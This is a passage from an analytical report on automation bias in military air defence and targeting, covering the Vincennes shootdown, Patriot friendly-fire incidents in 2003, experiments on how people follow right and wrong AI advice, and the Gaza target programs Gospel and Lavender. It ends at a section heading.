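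The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and some of its crew identified the aircraft as a regular civil flight. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and nobody had detected any military radar. It was therefore possible to read the evidence correctly at the time. But unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading toward it, so comparing the two ships does not show how much of the error came from expectation and how much from workload.

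Officials disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought a correct report would probably not have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching and silent. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view fits Rogers's behaviour better, because Rogers had held fire at 20 miles for lack of confirmation, and an aircraft diving towards the ship would have looked like confirmation.

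### Ding's explanation

When early findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that they blamed the sailors rather than Aegis. Ding, a political scientist, argues that blaming the sailors overlooks decisions made more than a decade earlier. He counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the official report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

RCA used a waterfall process, in which developers fix the requirements first and users test the product near the end, when changes are expensive. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, told Ding that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. In the 1970s, he had urged RCA to add an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers objected that the display had little room, that operators already had too much information, and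 that the radar might not measure changes in height well enough. His supervisor also said the Navy had never asked for the indicator.

Jaffe was recalling these arguments more than 40 years later, but other evidence supports him. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. A GAO report based on interviews from before the incident also found that Aegis crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the threats in their tests. Such tests would not have revealed how hard the displays were to use in a confused battle.

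Ding contrasts his explanation with two established theories. Normal accidents theory holds that complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another will inevitably fail in unexpected ways, and the change of track number could be an example. Ding argues that the risk was foreseeable and that designers should at least have added an alert. High-reliability organisation theory holds that good training and a strong safety culture can prevent such accidents. Ding doubts that better training would have been enough, because even an experienced crew could have struggled with the displays.

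His account explains the missing climb indicator and the silent change of track number well. Expectation and the organisation of the crew better explain the first reports of an F-14, and why an experienced officer did not look at an accurate number in front of him. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, leaving a less experienced one to coordinate the consoles. Crist concluded that this had removed a check on the information reaching the captain. The internal voice circuit was also so crowded that people struggled to pass messages.

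### Iran, the United States and the end of the war

The official American account initially repeated the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour, and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's inquiry contradicted all three claims. A government that already suspected American intentions could easily mistake such an honest error for a cover story.

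Iranian officials called the attack deliberate. According to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran's legal position was that the United States acted recklessly and unlawfully after repeatedly provoking Iranian forces. The two sides also disagreed about where the Vincennes had been. Its crew said in their warnings that it was in international waters, but Ding places it inside Iranian territorial waters.

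President Ronald Reagan sent Iran a note expressing deep regret but made no formal apology. In August, the Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew, and Crowe wrote that Iran bore the principal responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-defense officer, but the defense secretary ordered him to withdraw it. Iran took the matter to the UN Security Council and, in 1989, to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

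Neither Iran nor the United States responded to the shootdown by widening the war. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution, and the fighting with Iraq ended in August. Historians often cite the shootdown as one reason Iran accepted, because Iranian leaders could see it as a sign that the United States was prepared to fight on Iraq's side. But Iran was also losing ground to Iraq and running short of money, so the timing does not show how much the shootdown contributed.

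Some people have claimed that Iran took revenge by commissioning the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, that December, but this remains unproven. In 2001, a Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the bombing.

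## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. An American pilot also fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his jet. The Patriot crews that opened fire acted on a wrong classification from their computer, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had neglected correct data from their own ship.

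### How a battery classified a track

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station. In the station, a tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant fires the missile, according to lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

The Patriot's computer makes the first classification of each track by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria, including whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The two relevant IFF modes in Iraq were Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, and Mode 4, which was encrypted. An object that did not reply and whose flight profile matched the criteria could appear on the screen as a ballistic missile or as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and so threatens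 the battery itself.

Kahn and colleagues report that a 2002 Army manual made automatic engagement the default mode because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Whether the crew had to fire or could only stop the system from firing, their main contribution was to question the label on the screen, which they could not do without other information.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (British Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The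 aircraft did not answer an IFF query, and the crew fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

The crew had about one minute to decide and little information to check the label against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the transponder successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission.

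The board wrote that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was working apart from other units, not that the computer fired by itself. The news site Breaking Defense writes that Patriot batteries at the time fired automatically unless a person overrode them, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. The summary is the better evidence because the board had witness statements from both countries.

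The crew could have made one more check by waiting. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real missile could have destroyed the crew's radar and perhaps killed them while they waited. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than false alarms or the particular weapons Iraq had.

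The American investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation found the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes. It criticised the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The board also faulted the planners for routing returning aircraft without regard to where the Patriots were.

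The British explanation is more complete. Transponders fail, and a system that treats a descending aircraft with no transponder signal as a missile needs some other safeguard. The crew did over-rely on the label, but this is a poor example of automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, because the crew had almost no contrary evidence available. The people who wrote the criteria and the rules of engagement had much more time than the crew to think about false alarms.

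### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, a military spokesman said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. *Machine Failing* dates the incident to 25 March and says the pilot destroyed the battery, but the spokesman spoke the day after the event and is probably right on both points.

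According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Both sides therefore made a mistake, as the Patriot tracked a friendly jet and the jet attacked the Patriot. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the battery as preparing to fire. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds, without giving a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the equipment on automatic. If this is true, nobody was at the console to question the label or stop a launch.

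The third incident killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, on 2 April. The investigation described in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken his F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. The military's public summary did not explain the misidentification. It took more than 20 months to appear, according to a report by Thomas Ricks of the Washington Post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

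Jeffrey Ding offers a technical explanation in *Machine Failing*. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks", false trajectories that looked like those of ballistic missiles. If that is what happened, the agreement between two batteries was weak evidence of a real missile, because the second radar helped produce the error.

Accounts of the launch conflict. In Breaking Defense's account, the Army responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting its launchers on standby but leaving the computers in automatic mode so they could keep tracking threats. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered, "bring your launchers to ready". He meant that the crews should prepare to fire, but the launchers reconnected to a computer that was still in automatic mode, and it fired.

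Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Lewis wrote that the operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

The two versions describe different mistakes. In the first, nobody chose to fire at that moment, and the officer misunderstood what his order would make the equipment do. In the second, a person made the final decision and confirmed the machine's error, which is a clear case of automation bias. The official finding that soldiers violated launch procedures fits both versions. Lewis's account deserves somewhat more weight because he studied the matter early. The Defense Science Board lists him among the experts who briefed it on Patriot's performance in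 2003 and 2004.

### Four thousand friendly sorties for each missile

Patriot did well against ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles did any damage. But the coalition also flew some 41,000 aircraft sorties in the same 30 days, creating what the board called a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio".

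The board concluded that operating Patriot largely automatically and training operators to trust its software suited heavy missile attacks but matched the actual war poorly. Patriot had no air-defence role in Iraq, although friendly aircraft flew within its radar coverage. Its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

Some of the software was older than Patriot. Breaking Defense, drawing on a paper by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, traces much of it to Safeguard, an American system for intercepting intercontinental missiles high in the atmosphere. Nearly everything that Safeguard's radars detected there would have been hostile, and a single miss could have killed millions, so a strong bias towards shooting made sense. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where a miss usually did less harm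 and a mistaken shot was much more likely.

The base-rate formula shows how much the surroundings matter. Suppose that the system recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes 1% of friendly aircraft for missiles. These error rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements of Patriot. With one missile for every 4,000 friendly sorties,

P(missile given an alert) = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 × 4,000) ≈ 2.4%

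With the unrounded figures of nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, the answer is about 2.1%. In a battle with as many missiles as friendly aircraft, the same system would be right 99% of the time. Better discrimination helps, but it has to be very good:

| Assumed share of friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | False alerts per 4,000 friendly sorties | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 2.4% |
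| 0.1% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 71% |

A false-alert rate of 1% per sortie would have produced about 410 false alerts in Iraq, but Patriot crews fired on only two friendly aircraft. The rate must therefore have been well below 1%, or crews must have dismissed most of the false alerts. Counting only the nine ballistic missiles and these two aircraft, crews fired at the wrong target in two of 11 engagements, or 18%. That figure leaves out every false alert that a crew recognised in time, so it doesn't measure how reliable the labels were. Sorties are also a crude measure of how many chances there were for a false alert. The board pointed out that, with about 60 batteries in the field, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur.

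The calculation for the Tornado has another gap, because the nine attacks were all by ballistic missiles and don't show how common Iraqi anti-radiation missiles were. A crew judging that alert needed to know what Iraq could launch at a radar, and the British board wanted the computer's criteria to reflect the same information.

The crews in Iraq were trusting a system whose weaknesses were already known to others in the US military. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Ding cites Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, who found that operational tests had shown Patriot could misidentify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operators' training.

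### From trust to fear

According to the account of the launchers on standby, the Army first responded to the shootdown of the Tornado by restricting its Patriot batteries. If that account is correct, the restriction reduced the danger only while everyone understood which part of the system it had switched off. There is no sign that it weakened the missile defence, since no Iraqi missile got through to a defended area.

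The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the military analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that allied aircrews felt more stress whenever they flew within range of a Patriot. When a Patriot radar locked on to their aircraft, more than a few crews manoeuvred hard to escape and released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. They also made frantic calls asking airborne control aircraft to get the battery to break its lock.

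This fear probably does not amount to under-reliance. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a risk of only about one in 20,000 per flight, but the Tornado was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war, so for British crews their own side's air defence was deadlier than Iraq's. A pilot under a radar lock also could not tell whether the crew below had recognised the mistake. Evasion was reasonable for each pilot, even though having many aircraft dodge their own side's air defences is dangerous and can make friendly flight paths harder to recognise.

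According to Brookings, the Army's manual now requires crews to engage aeroplanes, helicopters and cruise missiles manually, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Crews may choose manual or automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic. These rules depend on the computer classifying the target correctly. In 2003 it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so requiring manual engagement of aircraft would not by itself have protected either of them.

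### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show that an organisation can lead its people to rely on a machine. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and trained crews in a way that critics described as rote drill. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it further. The Navy had several sailors work on identifying each track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

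The three authors conclude from the Patriot and Vincennes incidents that doctrine and training shape automation bias, and that the risk of a lethal mistake remains whether the preference is for the machine or for people.

In some of the incidents, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring human consent made little difference because the Army had taught crews to give it quickly. The British board and an Army laboratory team independently reached a similar view of the training. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, the laboratory team found "no surprises" because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

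The contrast with the Navy is weaker. The Vincennes is an awkward example of people distrusting a machine, because Aegis had never identified the airliner as civilian and the crew trusted a misleading transponder reading. Under the Navy's manual, crews also had to assume, as a last resort, that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it did not return the correct IFF response. A crew following that rule, with one minute to decide about a Tornado that was not returning the correct response, would also have fired. Better communications might have saved the aircraft under either service's doctrine.

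A more recent accident supports the second part of the conclusion, because the US Navy's tradition of human judgement did not prevent it. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, and that both aviators ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a near miss with a second aircraft and many contributing problems, some of them systemic.

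None of this shows which service's approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues chose cases where something had gone wrong. The two services also faced different threats, in different wars, with different numbers of friendly and civilian aircraft nearby. A fair comparison would count how often each system mislabelled a harmless aircraft and how often the crew noticed, including occasions when the crew held fire and no inquiry followed.

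## Experiments on following and rejecting AI advice about targets

Two linked experiments tested how people respond to right and wrong advice in a simple military task, telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The participants were about 9,000 members of the public in the first experiment and cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in the second.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

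*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city residents.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell by checking the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The experiment had four steps:

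1. Participants classified five practice aircraft with a clear view and no time limit, and learned each time whether they were right.
2. In each of ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to classify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. The first five rounds were easier than the last five.
3. A supposed team member then told them whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. This adviser was either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing".
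4. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

In about one round in nine, participants instead read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. In the other rounds, chance determined who the adviser was, how well tested it supposedly was, and whether its advice was right. If each combination was equally likely, as the published counts suggest, half of all advice was wrong, which is no better than random guessing on a question with two possible answers. The supposedly well-tested advisers were then no more accurate than the others, and participants had no way of knowing any of this.

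Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, describing it as extensively tested raised that rate by only 1.7 percentage points, while showing a harder picture raised it by 3.5. Participants changed their answers more often after advice from a human analyst than from an algorithm if the adviser was described as well tested, but less often if it was described as poorly tested. After advice from an algorithm, people who had classified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who had got them all wrong.

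Changing an answer after advice isn't necessarily over-reliance, because good advice can correct a mistake. Participants classified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Many therefore had little reason to trust their own judgement, and following a supposedly well-tested adviser was often sensible.

### The knowledge curve

Horowitz and Kahn studied how a person's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They drew on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who knew a little to follow it too readily, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as its accuracy warranted.

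They measured background on an index from 0 to 1. Familiarity with AI, such as having followed news about it, made up two fifths of the score. Experience, such as programming or using applications that contain AI, made up another two fifths, and a two-question quiz supplied the rest. The estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from an algorithm rose and then fell on the index and on each of its parts:

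| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge (quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The right-hand end of the curve is weaker than the table suggests. In the statistical model, a participant with index score *x* differs from one with a score of zero, in the log-odds of changing an answer, by

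1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This expression is largest at *x* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, where the chance of switching is about 25%. It falls to 16% at *x* = 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics was 0.86, for which the formula gives about 19%. The average score was 0.23 and three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the rising part of the fitted curve is based on far more people than the falling part. Only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. In the raw averages, switching peaks at a lower score than in the model, close to the average, so the people most inclined to switch knew about as much about AI as the typical participant.

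The curve alone also can't show that experts have better judgement. People at both ends switched at similar rates, and those rates don't distinguish people who ignore AI from people who use it selectively. Better evidence comes from a separate analysis of people who changed their answers after advice from an algorithm. Some changes corrected a mistake, and others made a right answer wrong. Among participants with poor practice scores, corrections rose from about 50% of these changes for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests calibrated trust, but the analysis leaves out everyone who kept their first answer.

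Among participants whose general trust in AI was below the median, being told that an algorithm had passed extensive tests made little difference to whether they followed it. Those with more trust were substantially more likely to follow an algorithm described as well tested than one described as poorly tested. Publishing a system's test results may therefore do little to persuade the people who are most sceptical of it.

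### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and reported it in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

There were reasons to expect either group to do better. Officers who feel pressure to decide quickly and do not know how an AI system works might rely on it too much. But West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they have a strong incentive to use military technology properly because they may depend on it in combat.

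The cadets knew more about AI, with an average background score of 0.41 against 0.25 for the public. Their general trust in AI was almost the same, at 0.61 against 0.59, but more cadets than civilians found AI exciting, and more worried that it was dangerous. Cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 points.

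To measure automation bias, Kahn and her co-authors used only the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave the advice. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not always check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Wrong advice followed | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
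| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures come from a regression on 870 rounds with wrong advice, controlling for each participant's practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, whose result is based on only 20 mistakes.

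### What the percentages divide by

The 9.0% and 3.9% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, including those in which its advice was right. If half the advice was wrong, the public followed 143 of about 796 pieces of wrong advice (18%), and the cadets followed 20 of about 258 (8%). These rates are almost the same as the adjusted probabilities. They are more useful than the 9.0% and 3.9% for judging how often people follow a system's advice when it is wrong.

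The same correction makes the aversion figures implausible. The public received right advice in about 796 rounds and the cadets in about 258, so 718 and 229 rejections would mean that both groups turned down right advice about 90% of the time. More likely, the count includes people who had no advice to reject because they had already given the right answer and kept it when the algorithm agreed.

Kahn and colleagues appear to have kept every round in which an algorithm gave the advice, although they write that they kept only those in which it contradicted the participant's first answer. An algorithm gave the advice in about four rounds out of nine, so 702 people with five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 such rounds, and 236 cadets about 524. The reported totals are close, at 1,592 and 516. If the algorithm was right half the time at random, it would have contradicted the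 first answer in only about half of those rounds, whatever the participants' skill.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how people use AI assistants, avoids this problem by calculating both reliance rates only from cases in which the person's first decision differs from the AI's.

A rough calculation shows how much this could change the West Point results. Suppose first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice (52% for the public and 77% for the cadets). The public would then have given a wrong first answer in about 382 of the rounds with right advice. They switched in about 78 of these, rejecting about 80% of the corrections. The cadets would have been wrong in about 59 rounds and switched in about 29, rejecting about half. But time pressure probably made first answers less accurate than in practice. If the cadets' first answers were right only 60% of the time, they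 rejected about 72% of the corrections.

These estimates depend on guesses about the first answers and on the assumption that every switch after right advice was a correction. Still, they show that the groups could really differ in aversion even though their figures are nearly identical. They also undermine the paper's finding that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice, since the count of discounted advice seems to include advice that people agreed with. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that someone who does not switch may be confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the algorithm. Only the data for each round could show how large either group's aversion was.

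The paper also gives two different sets of rates for how often people changed their answers. In its summary tables, the public changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice and the cadets in 14%. In the text, the rates are 11.6% and 6.5%, about half as high, and the difference isn't explained. The lower figures may count only changes towards the adviser's answer. If so, in about half of all changes, people abandoned an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, which would look more like guessing than reliance. The cadets changed their answers less often in both sets, so the comparison between the groups still holds, but neither set can be used to measure over-reliance.

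### Explaining the cadets' result

Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education, including training with AI, helped the cadets use the advice appropriately. They accept that the experiment cannot prove this, because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point and the cadets differed from the public in many other ways.

One difference between the public and the cadets was skill at the task. The public's practice scores looked much like guessing. They averaged 52% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, while guessing would have produced an average of 50% and a standard deviation of about 22 points. Some may not have understood the instructions or made much effort. The cadets could often see that the algorithm was wrong. The gap between the groups remained in a regression that adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain it.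 But scores on five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill, and an even cruder measure of attention.

Knowledge of AI does not explain the gap well either. The regression showed no clear link between AI background and following wrong advice, and the cadets still did better after it adjusted for background. It could detect only a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey. Still, if lessons about AI were the main cause, people with more AI background should probably have made fewer mistakes.

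The two groups were also tested three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became much more common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is sound, but how people respond to the words "AI algorithm" could easily have changed. They also accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect greater exposure since 2022. A new sample of American students, tested at the same time as the cadets, would have made a better comparison than young adults from nine countries.

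The cadets were all taking a compulsory course in international relations, so they came from across the academy and not just from technical subjects. But only 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

Even the term "automation bias" may not fit the aircraft experiment. According to the rates in the text, members of the public changed their answers after 12.1% of an algorithm's recommendations and 11.1% of a human analyst's. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the cockpit experiment with automated checklists, by contrast, automation accounted for most of the errors. The aircraft experiment shows much more about how readily people accept advice than about whether they give special weight to a machine's. It also has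 no baseline for how often people would change their answers without advice, because participants who received none could not revise theirs.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and her co-authors take this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they knew, but the description of the testing was unrelated to the adviser's real accuracy. A soldier who responds strongly to claims about testing will make better decisions when the claims are true, and worse ones when a manufacturer has exaggerated them or the tests covered different conditions.

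The task also left out much of what makes military decisions difficult, including the risk that a mistake would kill someone. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it could not show whether cadets would miss a threat that a system failed to flag. Half the advice was wrong, and no armed force would knowingly buy a system that inaccurate. Since people tend to check a consistently accurate aid less carefully, the cadets' 8% could understate how often officers would follow the rarer mistakes of a good system.

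The result weakens the claim that military people inevitably defer to machines. It does not show that military training generally protects against over-reliance, because armed forces train people in different ways. The Patriot crews in Iraq, for example, had been trained to trust their computer. Kahn and her co-authors similarly warn that standard procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The mistake would then be the organisation's, and testing individual soldiers would not reveal it.

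### What officers say they would trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed a more experienced group in October 2023: officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the US military will draw many of its future generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. His earlier summary for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but verify*, reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes the group as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military as a whole.

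The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of something at once to estimate the effect of each. Officers imagined US Army forces adopting a new AI technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. They rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, for a total of more than 800 ratings. The versions differed in where the technology operated, its purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused, the friendly lives it saved, its contribution to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country used it.

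Lushenko converted the ratings, which ran from strong distrust to strong trust, to a scale from 0 to 1. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, or a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. Using the technology to collect intelligence rather than to carry out strikes raised trust by 0.07. Using it to protect forces raised trust by 0.05, but the evidence for this was weaker. Officers also placed more trust in systems that retained some human control, reduced civilian and friendly deaths, contributed more to the mission, or came under international regulation.

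One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Another distrusted any system that might kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. These answers contradict the idea that officers trust military AI automatically. When Lushenko repeated a scenario to check for careless answers, the officers' ratings agreed 87% of the time.

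Calibrated trust must rise with accuracy, but the survey made calibration easy by stating how precise each system was. In an operation, officers would have to judge whether the precision measured in a test still applied. Stated trust may also be a poor guide to behaviour. The West Point cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than the public did but followed its wrong advice less often, and the regression showed no clear link between attitudes to AI and those mistakes. Lushenko's results therefore cannot be converted into rates of over-reliance or under-reliance.

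The survey provides even less evidence about decisions in a crisis. The officers rated a technology that soldiers were using in a war already under way, and did not consider an AI system's advice on whether to start or widen one. Lushenko nevertheless presents the survey as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions and argues that the same attitudes probably apply at every level of war.

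Lushenko cites two other studies of military personnel. He says Miron and colleagues (2025) found that broadly similar factors shaped attitudes to AI among senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. In 2017, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that US personnel who coordinated air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed those findings. Such a preference would be under-reliance only if drones would have done the job at least as well.

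Trust in AI also seems to vary with rank and experience. In November 2023, Lushenko gave his survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, an American programme for future officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission. This is a reason not to generalise from the West Point cadets to other young officers, or from young officers to their commanders.

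## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza, 2023–2024

Participants in the aircraft experiments chose how much weight to give an algorithm's advice. Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war say their commanders decided in advance how thoroughly staff had to check a computer's suggestions before an air strike. The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. The officers described two programs, Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which suggested places to attack, and Lavender, which scored people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledges both but says they only help analysts, who must verify every target independently.

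### One program for places, another for people

The most detailed description of the software is in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted.

Gospel draws on a data store called "the pool", which holds intercepted communications, satellite images and social-media data. Hundreds of algorithms search the pool for signs of military activity. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that militants used to hide their digging when they buried a rocket. Gospel then gives the coordinates of a suspected tunnel, rocket or other site. An analyst vets the suggestion, and a senior officer adds it to the target bank, a list of possible targets. A commander decides separately whether to strike.

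Lavender, which dates from 2020, gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to the armed groups Hamas or Islamic Jihad. A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed address and phone number. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast interview, the journalist Yuval Abraham says that the IDF scored Gaza's whole population, more than two million people, and treated anyone above an arbitrary cut-off as a militant. To find suspects, officers used a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a suspect came home, where his family was likely to be with him.

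Gospel and Lavender overlap. Dwoskin describes Gospel as an umbrella system that also took in other algorithms' estimates, and +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reported in November 2023 that Gospel recommended the homes of suspected militants. But Gospel's typical error is about what a building contains, while Lavender's is about who a person is. An attack can also kill the wrong person when Lavender's score is right. Common Dreams quotes an officer who said that suspects often passed their phones to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and that the IDF then bombed that person at home with his family. He said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way.

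### Anonymous officers and official denials

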